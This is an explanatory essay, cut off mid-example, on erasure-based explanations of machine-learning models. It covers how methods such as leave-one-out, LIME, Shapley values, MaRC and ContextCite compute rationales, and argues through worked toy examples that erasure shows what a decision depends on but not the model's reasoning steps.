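# What input-erasure rationales show about a model, and whether that is enough for quality assurance

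## What is an input-erasure rationale, and what would make it faithful?

An input-erasure rationale explains a single decision of a machine-learning model by identifying the parts of the input that the decision depended on, usually words in a text or regions of an image. The evidence comes from erasing those parts, running the model again, and seeing whether the output changes. The simplest version of this experiment needs no access to the inside of the model, so it appeals to people who have to check systems they did not build. The main criticism of these rationales is that they show what a model relies on but not how it gets from there to an answer.

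Online advertisers, for example, do not want their brands to appear beside pornography, so companies use text classifiers to flag adult web pages and keep ads off them. In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, Martens and Provost give the explanation for one flagged page. Erasing the words "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult" changes its label from adult to non-adult. Erasing only some of the six does not change the label, because the procedure looks for a set with no unnecessary words. "Welcome" seemed strange to Martens and Provost at first, but they then realized that adult sites often open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age.

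If the owner of the page complains, a reviewer can use this list to name the words behind the flag. She can also test whether the classifier would flag a bookshop that welcomes visitors to its adult fiction section. But the list doesn't show how the classifier used "welcome". Each of the six words may add a fixed amount to a total, or "welcome" may count only when "adult" and "enter" are also present. Either classifier could produce the same list. The remark about entry pages doesn't show which one did, because it is a fact about adult websites that Martens and Provost brought to the list themselves.

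### Scores, cues and rationales

Here, a model is a function that takes an input *x* and returns an output, such as the label "adult". The label has a score *s*(*x*), a number that rises with the model's support for that label. The score is often a probability, and a simple classifier applies the label when the score passes a threshold. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses these definitions and adds that when the input changes, the score must still measure support for the original label, even if the model now returns a different one.

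The model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Erasure means deleting some tokens, masking them with a placeholder, or replacing them with something meant to carry no information, then running the model again. For images, the usual substitute is a blur or a patch of plain colour. A network may still treat a plain patch as informative, so *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) averages over several substitutes.

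A cue is any part of the input whose presence affects the output. A rationale, also called a highlight or an extractive rationale, is a subset of the input that a person or program offers as the basis of a decision. Because a rationale is a claim, it can be wrong. It may leave out cues or include words that made no difference. An attribution gives each part of the input an importance score. One way to compute these scores is to erase each token in turn and record how far the model's score falls. One way to get a rationale is then to keep only the few tokens with the highest importance scores. This discards the scores themselves, so a reviewer given six words cannot tell which of them mattered most.

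### What people have wanted from rationales

The term "rationale" goes back to work in which people supplied the rationales. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, wanted to train classifiers on less data. Their annotators read film reviews and highlighted the phrases that would tell someone to see the film or to stay away. The researchers made contrast copies of each review, each with one highlighted phrase removed, and trained the classifier to be less confident about the copies than about the original. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. This method already used erasure, but to train the classifier. The highlights recorded what a human reader had found telling, and annotators were told not to go out of their way to mark everything.

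In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) had the model do the highlighting. They wanted justifications for its predictions because in fields such as medicine, people need to be able to verify the basis of a prediction before acting on it. One component of their system selects a few phrases and another predicts from those phrases alone. Training rewards selections that are short, coherent and lead to the right prediction. For a beer review with five stars for appearance, the system should select "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The researchers used human highlights only to evaluate the system. The best result was 96% precision on appearance, meaning that 96% of the selected words fell in sentences that annotators had marked as being about appearance.

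Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, proposed erasure as a general way to find out why neural networks make mistakes. They erased input words, single dimensions of word vectors, and single units inside the network, and measured how far the model's support for the correct label fell. Sometimes the support rose instead. Erasing "bonehead" from "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" helped the model classify a strongly positive sentence, which suggests that the model had treated the word as an ordinary insult. They also searched for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the decision, the kind of explanation that Martens and Provost had defined for document classifiers a couple of years earlier.

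These projects used different datasets and metrics, so their results were hard to compare. To address this, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) introduced a benchmark in *ERASER*. It combines seven datasets, ranging from film reviews to clinical trial reports, in which people have marked the evidence for each label. It scores a model's rationales by comparing them with the human ones, and by measuring how the model's confidence changes when the rationale, or everything else, is erased. DeYoung and colleagues offered the erasure scores as a starting point and said that how to measure faithfulness was an open question.

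### Convincing and faithful

Agreement with human highlights measures plausibility, and loss of confidence under erasure measures faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argued that researchers were harming the field by confusing the two. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it "reflects the true reasoning process of the model". An explanation can have either without the other, as two extreme cases in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2022) show. A copy of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but convince nobody. If someone asked people which words they would have relied on and presented their answers as the model's explanation, it would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model.

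Usefulness doesn't show that a rationale is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg demonstrate this with a hypothetical system that colours the words of a text by their supposed importance. It colours random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People do better at their task with this system because a sensible-looking explanation tends to accompany a right answer, even though the colours are unrelated to what the model relied on. The system is far-fetched, since it would have to detect when the model is wrong, but any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve people's results, however the model reached its answers.

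Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation was true of the model would not need the explanation. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. In that case, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

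Erasure would quickly expose the invented system, because on most texts removing the coloured words would change the score about as much as removing any other random words. Real measurements also show that a ranking that agrees better with human highlights can be worse at finding the words a model used. On ERASER's film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues ranked the words of each review by attention, the weights with which a network combines its tokens, and by LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the effects of many edits to the input. On a measure of agreement with the human highlights where 1 is perfect, attention scored 0.42 and LIME scored 0.28, barely above the 0.26 of a random ranking. But removing LIME's top words lowered the model's confidence by 0.19 on average, against 0.13 for attention and 0.06 for random words.

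### Two claims under one word

When someone calls a rationale faithful because it does well under erasure, they may mean that the model's decision depended on the words in the rationale. They may also mean that the model reasoned from those words to the answer by the steps a reader would naturally imagine. The erasure experiment is direct evidence of dependence, but it is much less clear whether it carries any weight as evidence about the reasoning.

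Both meanings are in current use. DeYoung and colleagues call a rationale faithful if it influenced the prediction, which is a claim about dependence. Shanklin and colleagues likewise ask whether an explanation "accurately represents the model's behavior for a particular input". Jacovi and Goldberg, like Lyu and colleagues, define faithfulness by the reasoning process, the intermediate steps by which a model gets from input to output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) keeps that definition but grants that nobody can observe the process directly, so researchers have to use proxies, which may capture different aspects of it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) says a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. This is still a standard about behaviour, but it requires more than dependence in a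 single case.

Authors also shift from one meaning of faithfulness to the other. Brinner and Zarrieß test the faithfulness of their rationales by erasure alone and conclude that the explanations are faithful to the model's "reasoning process". In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026), a faithful explanation reports "which features the model relies on, or more generally what the model computes", although the second is a much broader requirement. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes this habit across the literature, where most treatments either define faithfulness informally, as a match with the model's actual reasoning, or substitute specific tests for it.

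*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that knowing where a network looks in an image "does not tell the user what it is doing with that part". The paper shows two heat maps for a photograph of a dog, one offered as evidence that the photograph shows a Siberian husky and the other as evidence that it shows a transverse flute. The maps look almost the same. They came from attention rather than erasure, and an erasure test might have distinguished the two labels. But an erasure rationale also identifies only parts of the input, so the reader still has to infer what the model does with them.

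Human highlights have the same limit. In the pilot study by Zaidan and colleagues, two annotators sometimes marked overlapping passages and drew opposite conclusions from them. One annotator took a passage beginning "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason to call the review positive, and the other took it as a reason to call the review negative. Presumably one gave more weight to the flaws, but the highlighting doesn't show this.

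There is a reasonable case for accepting explanations that show only what a decision depends on. Martens and Provost considered explanations that retrace a system's steps and saw little use for them in statistical models, where the trace shows a mathematical function turning data into a score without explaining the score. An advertiser or site owner who asks why a page was blocked wants to know which words were responsible. On this view, people who demand the reasoning process are partly demanding something that would not help most of those who ask for explanations. That seems reasonable for a blocked advertisement, but Martens and Provost themselves set aside applications such as credit scoring, where regulators require that every decision be justifiable, often before the system goes into use.

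Readers may also believe more about a rationale than its makers have tested. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, list what a person might reasonably believe on seeing highlighted text: that it supports the decision, that it would suffice for the decision, that it includes all the information behind the decision, or that the model selected it first and decided afterwards. The highlight looks the same whichever of these is true, so they call the plain requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". They would also drop the word "rationale", partly because it credits the model with a human intention that it may not have. Shanklin and colleagues agree that the requirement is incomplete, and they show that the problem arises even before reasoning is considered, because two erasure-based tests can rank the same pair of explanations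 in opposite order.

The difference between the two claims matters to anyone who has to approve a system. Quality assurance consists of planned checks that give justified confidence that a system meets stated requirements. Some requirements are about what a model may rely on, while others are about how it decides. How far does evidence that a decision depended on certain words support a conclusion about the model's reasoning, and how much of quality assurance can be done with that evidence alone?

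## How is a rationale computed and scored by erasing input?

Researchers have devised dozens of ways to explain a model by erasing input. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) analyses 26 of them and finds that each is defined by three choices: how to remove parts of the input, which output to watch, and how to summarise the results. Any option for one choice can be combined with any option for the others.

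A toy classifier shows how much these choices matter. Suppose that a company uses it to pick out complaints from its mail, and that its score for the label "complaint" is

*s*(*x*) = logistic(−1 + 3[refund] + 1[angry])

Here [refund] is 1 if the message contains the word "refund" and 0 if it doesn't, and [angry] works the same way. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number *z* into a probability. For the message "angry customer wants refund", the sum in the brackets is 3 and the score is 0.953. Erasing only "refund" lowers the sum to 0 and the score to 0.500. Erasing only "angry" gives 2 and 0.881, and erasing both gives −1 and 0.269. Erasing "customer" or "wants" doesn't change the score. A reviewer would normally see only the scores, but in this example we can check them against the formula.

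### Removing a word and watching the score

The toy classifier treats a deleted word as absent, but most models need a complete input, so a method has to replace whatever it removes. For images, the replacement is usually a blur or a plain patch. Covert and colleagues list other options, such as setting values to zero or filling the gap with a generative model's output. Blurring removes fine detail but leaves large shapes such as mountains, so the model still receives some of the removed region's information.

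Another option is to average the score over values the missing part might have had. Suppose that one message in ten contains "refund", regardless of its other words. The score without "refund" is then 0.1 × 0.953 + 0.9 × 0.500 = 0.545, and the effect of the word shrinks from 0.453 to 0.407. Both results are valid, but deletion compares the message with one that doesn't mention a refund, while averaging compares it with a typical message that is otherwise the same. Covert and colleagues prefer to average over replacements that fit the rest of the input, arguing that only this option is consistent with the axioms of probability. However, it is hard to compute. Cruder replacements can produce text unlike anything in the model's training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone.

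The choice of output changes the numbers even more. Erasing "refund" lowers the probability by 0.453 and erasing "angry" lowers it by 0.072, so by this measure "refund" matters about six times as much. The same erasures lower the log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), by 3 and 1. They lower the logarithm of the probability by 0.645 and 0.078, a ratio of about eight. Only the drops in log-odds equal the weights in the formula, because this particular classifier sums its weights on that scale.

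Li and colleagues divide the change in log-probability by the original log-probability. When a model is almost certain, the original log-probability is close to zero, so the ratio can become very large. In their tests on film reviews, the word "masterpiece" had an importance of 104 for one network and 3.3 for a simpler one. They attribute such gaps to the first network's better control over which information it keeps, but some of the difference may reflect that network's greater confidence in its predictions.

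They also calculate importance from the score of the correct label, which may not be the label the model chose. Their importance scores therefore measure how much a word helps the model reach the correct label, rather than how much the model's decision depends on that word. If the customer's message turned out not to be a complaint, "refund" would get a negative importance because it pushed the classifier towards a mistake, even though the decision depended on it just as much.

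### Turning erasures into attributions and rationales

The simplest summary comes from erasing one part at a time, which is called leave-one-out. For the toy message, it gives 0.453 to "refund", 0.072 to "angry" and 0 to the other two words. An input with *d* parts needs *d* + 1 model calls, one for the full input and one for each erasure, so this message needs five.

These attributions add up to 0.524, but erasing both words lowers the score by 0.684. The logistic curve is nearly flat close to 1, so erasing "angry" lowers the score by only 0.072 while "refund" is still there, but by 0.231 once "refund" is gone. Leave-one-out tests each word only with all the others present, so if either of two words would be enough for the decision, it may give both a score near zero.

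A method can also look for a rationale directly, without computing attributions first. For example, it can find the smallest set of words that keeps the score above some threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the rationale for the toy message is "refund" alone, which scores 0.881. With a threshold of 0.9, it is "refund" and "angry". The length of the rationale therefore depends partly on the threshold the user picks. A method can also look for the fewest words whose removal changes the label, as Martens and Provost did for web pages.

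Finding the smallest set for certain may require testing every subset of the input. There are 16 subsets for four words and more than a million for 20, so practical methods don't test them all. One method for images repeatedly removes regions that don't reduce the probability of the correct class. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate model to choose which words to erase. Such searches can find a set that works without showing that no smaller one exists.

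LIME erases random combinations of parts and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. For each sampled subset *S* of the input that remains, the linear model predicts a score of *b*₀ plus the weights *b*ᵢ of the parts in *S*. LIME chooses the weights that minimise

Σ π(*S*) · (*b*₀ + Σ *b*ᵢ − *s*(*S*))² + Ω(*b*)

The function π sets how much each sample counts, and Ω is a penalty that usually pushes small weights to zero. The fitted weights are the attributions. If every combination of words in the toy message counts equally and there is no penalty, "refund" gets 0.532, "angry" gets 0.151, and *b*₀ is 0.309. The linear model is then off by 0.040 on each of the four possible scores, because it can't reproduce the bend in the logistic curve.

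An exact fit would need all 2ᵈ subsets, so users take a sample. For film reviews, Brinner and Zarrieß used 50 model calls per text, each on a copy with several short runs of words replaced by padding, the filler tokens that bring texts to a standard length. With so few samples, the weights are estimates, and another random draw may give different ones. LIME's weights also depend on π. Covert and colleagues prove that if π counts only the full input and the inputs with one part missing, these weights become the leave-one-out scores.

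Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Here, the method starts from an empty input, adds the parts one by one, and credits each part with the change it causes, averaged over every possible order. If "refund" comes first in the toy message, it raises the score from 0.269 to 0.881, a gain of 0.612, and "angry" then adds 0.072. If "angry" comes first, it adds 0.231 and "refund" adds 0.453. The averages are 0.532 for "refund" and 0.151 for "angry", which before rounding add up to the total gain of 0.684.

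LIME gave the same numbers as Shapley averaging above only because the example has two words that matter. With three or more interacting words, equal weighting and Shapley averaging generally disagree. Covert and colleagues consider the Shapley value the most complete of these summaries, since it divides the whole change in the score among the parts and accounts for how they interact. But it still compresses those interactions into one number per part. Erasing "angry" lowers the score by either 0.072 or 0.231, depending on what else is in the message, but its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.151.

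Exact Shapley values also need all 2ᵈ subsets. Researchers usually estimate them by sampling some orders at random, which takes about *d* model calls per order. Brinner and Zarrieß sampled 25 orders per review, or roughly 12,500 calls for a text of 500 tokens. A special algorithm computes the values much faster for models built from decision trees.

### Optimising a mask

Brinner and Zarrieß's own method, MaRC, adjusts a mask gradually instead of testing separate subsets. Each word *i* has a mask value λᵢ between 0 and 1, and the model receives a blend of the original input *x* and an uninformative input *b*, which for text is a row of padding tokens:

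x̃ = λ · *x* + (1 − λ) · *b*

The blending happens in the vectors that represent the words, so MaRC can erase a word by half. A second input, x̃ᶜ = (1 − λ) · *x* + λ · *b*, reverses the mask and keeps what x̃ erases. MaRC looks for the mask that minimises

−L(x̃) + L(x̃ᶜ) + Ω_λ + Ω_σ

where L is usually the logarithm of the model's probability for the label. The four terms work as follows:

- −L(x̃) favours masks that keep enough of the text for a high score.
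- L(x̃ᶜ) penalises masks that leave evidence for the label among the erased words.
- Ω_λ is α_λ times the square of the average mask value. It penalises long rationales, and without it a mask could simply keep everything.
- Ω_σ is −α_σ times the average of log σᵢ, where σᵢ is a width attached to each word. The mask value of word *j* is logistic(Σ *w*ᵢ exp(−(*i* − *j*)²/σᵢ)), so a word with a large width spreads its weight *w*ᵢ over its neighbours. Rewarding large widths favours connected passages over scattered words, though sharp edges remain possible.

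If every mask value in the toy example has to be 0 or 1, α_λ is 1, and Ω_σ is left out, the total is −0.50 for keeping only "refund", −1.01 for keeping "refund" and "angry", and −0.26 for keeping the whole message. The rationale is the selection with the lowest total, "refund" and "angry". If α_λ is above about 3.7, the rationale shrinks to "refund". Including the smoothness term could instead add "customer wants", which stands between the two words and has no influence on the classifier.

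Brinner and Zarrieß tested the terms by leaving them out one at a time. Leaving out L(x̃ᶜ) lowered comprehensiveness, which is how far the score falls when the rationale is removed, from 0.518 to 0.304. Leaving out the smoothness term, Ω_σ, lowered agreement with the passages people had marked from 0.163 to 0.091, but raised comprehensiveness slightly, to 0.535. The smoothness term therefore seems to make rationales look more like human ones without making them capture more of what the model depends on. MaRC also needs the model's gradients, which show how the score responds to tiny changes in the input, so a reviewer who can only submit texts and see the scores can't use it.

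### Scoring the result

Once a method has produced a rationale *R*, two further erasures can score it. DeYoung and colleagues define the scores in ERASER as

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*R* alone)

For the rationale "refund", comprehensiveness is 0.953 − 0.500 = 0.453 and sufficiency is 0.953 − 0.881 = 0.072. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low value means that the rationale is nearly sufficient. "Refund" alone preserves most of the score, but the classifier also relies on other words. Adding "angry" to the rationale raises comprehensiveness to 0.684 and lowers sufficiency to 0.

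A rationale that includes the entire message gets the same perfect scores, so rationales can be compared fairly only if they are about equally long. DeYoung and colleagues therefore either give each method as many words as people marked on average in that dataset, or take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results. Brinner and Zarrieß average over 19 lengths, from 5% to 95% of the words. Comprehensiveness scores from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

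Both scores can be negative. On ERASER's yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, LIME had a sufficiency of −0.154, meaning the model was more confident with only LIME's top words than with the whole passage. The scores also need a baseline. On a dataset of short sentence pairs, keeping only LIME's top words lowered the model's confidence by 0.389, a large drop but smaller than the 0.487 from keeping random words.

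A method can also score well because it resembles the measures used to evaluate it. In Brinner and Zarrieß's comparison on film reviews, Shapley sampling had the best comprehensiveness (0.728) and sufficiency (−0.015). They were not surprised, because Shapley sampling adds words step by step and records the change in the model's score, which is close to what the two measures do. DeYoung and colleagues don't compute these measures for models that select a rationale and then predict from it alone, because they regard such rationales as faithful by construction.

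### Erasure for generated text

A language model that writes an answer has no fixed label whose probability can be measured. The usual solution is to keep the original answer, erase part of the prompt, and calculate the probability of that answer given the remaining prompt. The model processes the shortened prompt and the original answer together, without generating new text, and the probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

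*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies erasure to the documents that a model receives with a question. It splits the documents into sentences and repeatedly removes a random subset, on average half of them. It then fits a linear model to the log-odds of the original answer, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. This is essentially LIME with sentences as the parts and all samples weighted equally. To explain one statement in a longer answer, ContextCite holds the earlier part of the answer fixed and measures only the probability of that statement.

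In one example, ContextCite used 32 erasures to score 98 sentences. Normally 32 measurements can't determine 98 weights, but the penalty makes it possible if only a few sentences matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found to be common in summaries and answers to questions. They tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with two language models. One test removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how much the answer's log-probability fell, which is comprehensiveness on a different scale. Another checked whether the weights predicted the effects of new random erasures. With 32 erasures, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, including leave-one-out and attention.

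ContextCite looks for sentences that caused a statement, even if they don't support it. For example, a sentence that the model misread should get a high score if the misreading led the model to write something false. No sentence should get a high score when the model answers from what it learned in training. To separate the influence of training from that of the documents, *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adds a run without any documents, which shows how much of the answer the model can produce from memory. One drawback of holding the answer fixed is that a sentence that affects only the wording can get a high score. Erasing it makes the original wording less probable, even if the model would still give the same answer in other words.

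Leave-one-out also works for passages in a language model's prompt. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) score each passage by how much the log-probability of the answer falls when that passage is removed, and they focus on reducing the computation this takes. Storing the computation shared by prompts with the same beginning saves about half the work without changing the scores. Erasing whole paragraphs first, then testing sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered, saves more. For ten paragraphs of five sentences each, keeping the top two paragraphs means 22 model calls instead of 51, and half of the 22 are on a much shorter text.

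The largest savings in computation come from running the erasures on a smaller model of the same family. Liu and colleagues report total speedups of more than 300 times. The scores from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters correlated strongly with those from a 70-billion-parameter model. But evidence from a smaller model is indirect, so someone who has to approve the large model would want to repeat at least the important erasures on it. Liu and colleagues offer a version in which the small model discards unpromising passages and the large model scores the rest.

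Providers of many commercial models give users access to little more than the generated text and the log-probabilities of its tokens. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) tests attribution under this restriction. Long conversations are also difficult. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces statements back through conversations with AI agents, and in one of its datasets the median conversation has 77 sentences. At that length, ContextCite with 64 erasures has fewer measurements than weights to fit. It also needs 64 passes through the conversation for each statement, compared with one for a method that uses attention.

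### The number of model calls

For an input with *d* parts, the methods need roughly the following numbers of calls:

| Method | Model calls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | *d* + 1 | 5 for the toy message |
| Smallest sufficient subset | Up to 2ᵈ for an exhaustive search | 16 for the toy message |
| LIME | As many as the user samples; 2ᵈ for an exact fit | 50 per film review |
| Shapley values | 2ᵈ exactly, or about *d* per sampled order | About 12,500 for 500 tokens and 25 orders |
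| MaRC | Hundreds, each with a gradient calculation | Two to three minutes per text |
| ContextCite | One per erasure | 32 to 256 in the original tests |
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | 3 for one rationale | 0.953, 0.500 and 0.881 for "refund" |

This much computation is manageable for a single disputed decision but adds up in an audit. The film reviews in ERASER have 774 tokens on average, so leave-one-out on 10,000 of them would take about 7.75 million model calls. MaRC took two to three minutes per text on a small language model, so 10,000 texts processed one at a time would take two to three weeks.

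Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, show that the number of calls for leave-one-out need not grow with the length of the prompt. Their algorithm fades many parts of the prompt at once by random amounts and uses the derivatives of the score to estimate the effect of removing each part. For an error proportional to ε, the number of calls grows as √log(1/ε)/ε, which is about 215 calls for an ε of 0.01, ignoring a constant factor. They also prove that no algorithm using the same kind of information can do fundamentally better.

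The guarantee assumes stability, meaning that the higher-order effects of fading parts of the prompt shrink quickly. Each call also takes more computation than an ordinary one, and the algorithm needs access to the model's internals. Liaw and colleagues tested the algorithm on a single prompt with 12 passages, using a model with one billion parameters. The effects shrank over the four orders they measured, but they point out that with so few passages it may be faster to erase each one in turn.

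## Why do erasure tests leave the reasoning process open?

An erasure method may call a model five times or twelve thousand times, but each call returns only an output. More calls don't reveal the steps in between, for the following reason:

1. An erasure method runs the model on the original input and on altered copies of it, and works from the outputs alone.
2. If two models give the same outputs on those inputs, the method therefore gives them the same rationale.
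3. Two models can give the same outputs on those inputs but compute them by different steps.
4. The rationale therefore cannot show which steps a model took.

*Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) treats erasure as a function that takes an input and a list of parts to keep, and returns an output that doesn't depend on the erased parts. Every method the paper covers summarises the values of such a function. Some methods, such as MaRC, also need gradients, but two models that respond identically to tiny changes in the input have the same gradients.

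Tests of faithfulness are limited in the same way. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight of them, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, in a common form. Each test uses only the model's scores on the original input and on altered ones, so a rationale gets the same result for any two models with the same scores. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls studying a model through its inputs and outputs "behavioural interpretability". Mechanistic interpretability examines the computations inside the model.

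Different steps can produce the same outputs. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) points out that for any algorithm, infinitely many others give the same outputs on a finite set of inputs. Many of these differ only trivially, for example by adding one and then subtracting it again. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives a less trivial example with two small networks. In one, four units feed signals back to each other, while in the other, signals travel only forwards. The two networks behave identically at the moment when an experimenter reads the output, so no number of trials that set the input and read that output can tell them apart. Recording a single unit inside the network gives odds of 20 to 1 for the correct network after about 17 trials.

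### Two machines with the same rationale

Suppose two machines answer the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The lookup machine has a table entry that maps the pair (Dallas, capital) to "Austin". The two-step machine has no such entry. It looks up the state containing Dallas, gets Texas, and then looks up the capital of Texas.

Both machines give "Austin" a score of 0.95 on the full question and 0.05 if "Dallas", "capital" or both are missing. The other words have no effect. The following tests therefore give the same results for both machines. Leave-one-out gives each of the two words an importance of 0.90. Shapley averaging gives each word 0.45, because whichever word comes first adds nothing and the other adds 0.90. LIME, with every combination weighted equally and no penalty, also gives each word 0.45. The smallest set of words that keeps the score above 0.8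 is "Dallas" and "capital", with a comprehensiveness of 0.90 and a sufficiency of 0.

The lookup machine doesn't take the two steps, but a reader who sees the rationale "Dallas, capital" will probably imagine them, because a person might work out the answer that way.

Now suppose that Texas moves its capital to Houston. Both machines also have an entry for "What is the capital of Texas?", and an engineer changes that entry from "Austin" to "Houston" in each machine. The two-step machine uses the entry to answer the question about Dallas, so its answer changes to "Houston". The lookup machine still answers "Austin", because nobody has changed its entry for Dallas.

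| Test | Score for "Austin", lookup machine | Score for "Austin", two-step machine |
|---|---|---|
| Full question | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "Dallas" erased | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "capital" erased | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Both erased | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Full question after the update | 0.95 | 0.05 |

If a reviewer repeats the erasures after the update, the rationale is still "Dallas, capital" for both machines, even though one now answers "Houston" and the other "Austin". The engineer needs to know that the lookup machine has a separate entry for every city in Texas, and the rationale doesn't show this.

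### An axiom that requires identical attributions

Some researchers think attributions should not depend on how a model works inside. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) propose an axiom called implementation invariance, which requires an attribution method to give identical attributions to any two networks that give the same output for every input.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" argues that attribution means assigning credit or blame for an output to parts of the input, a definition that doesn't mention the implementation. It also notes that a network may have more parameters than it needs, so training can arrive at different sets of parameters that produce the same function. It would be strange if a word's importance depended on which set training reached.

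Erasure methods satisfy the axiom as long as they erase the same parts in the same way. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, among the methods that satisfy it. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the score back through the network layer by layer, don't satisfy it. They can give different attributions to functionally equivalent networks, which Sundararajan and colleagues consider a fundamental weakness.

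If the lookup machine's table covers every city that the two-step machine can handle, the two machines are functionally equivalent until the update. The axiom then requires every attribution method to give both machines the same attributions. This is reasonable if the question is which words the answer depends on, and Sundararajan and colleagues say the purpose of attribution is to understand a network's input-output behaviour. But if the question is how the machine got from those words to "Austin", no method that satisfies the axiom can give an informative answer.

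Attribution methods can also give different results for the same function because they divide the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. If the numbers change from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3) and gives all the credit to the number that became 1. Shapley averaging gives each number half. Neither result depends on how a program finds the smaller number.

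### Three assumptions about reasoning

Jacovi and Goldberg found a similar idea behind tests of faithfulness. They traced the tests they reviewed to three assumptions, whose validity they left for others to discuss:

- **The model assumption.** Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.
- **The prediction assumption.** A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
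- **The linearity assumption.** Some parts of the input matter more to the model's reasoning than others, and their contributions are independent.

The lookup machine and the two-step machine are a counterexample to the model assumption, under which equal predictions mean equal reasoning. If the assumption were true, erasure could show much more about reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg derive a test from the assumption, in which a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. A method that correctly reported one lookup in one machine and two in the other would fail this test.

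Jacovi and Goldberg describe work by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who trained models to mimic another model's predictions while producing different explanations. Under the model assumption, which holds that models making the same predictions reason in the same way, this shows that the explanation method is unfaithful. Without that assumption, the models may have reached the same predictions in different ways, so the different explanations could be correct.

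The prediction assumption has a similar problem. A machine could store a direct entry for Dallas, because people often ask about it, but work out the state first for Lubbock. The two questions are nearly identical and the answer to both is "Austin", but the steps are different. Faithful explanations of this machine would have to differ even though the inputs and outputs are similar, and under the prediction assumption, that counts against the explanation method.

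Jacovi and Goldberg connect the linearity assumption to heat maps and to the erasure tests that check them. The Dallas machines violate this assumption, because "Dallas" adds 0.90 to the score if "capital" is present and nothing if it isn't. A heat map can mark both words as important, but it can't show that each is useless without the other.

### Where a network looks and what it does there

Rudin makes a related argument about images. Saliency maps for the labels "husky" and "flute" look alike on the same picture of a dog, because such maps tend to highlight edges whatever label they explain. They could look the same even if the network were always wrong. Readers may not notice this because researchers often show only the map for the correct label. Rudin accepts that a map can help show which parts of an image a classifier ignores, but the map doesn't show how the classifier uses the rest.

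In an erasure test, covering the dog's face might lower the score for "husky" but hardly change the score for "flute". This would show that the face is evidence for "husky" and not for "flute", but not whether the network is responding to the shape of the ears, the texture of the fur or the colour of the eyes. Covering smaller patches could narrow this down, but it would still not show how the network combines these features.

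Rudin also discusses COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS's predictions with a simple model that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can come close to the predictions of one that uses only age and criminal history.

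In this case, matching predictions didn't even establish which cues COMPAS used. Someone who could run COMPAS could change one input while holding the others fixed, which would separate features that go together in real cases. Erasure has this advantage over fitting a model to past decisions. Rudin prefers to call explanations of this kind "summaries of predictions", and the name also suits erasure rationales.

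### What erasing combinations can rule out

Yang (2026), in *TRUE*, complains that methods which alter the input identify influential parts "in isolation" without modelling how the reasoning is organised. This is too harsh, because erasing several words together can reveal how they interact. Imagine an adding machine whose score for "Austin" is

*s* = 0.05 + 0.45[Dallas] + 0.45[capital]

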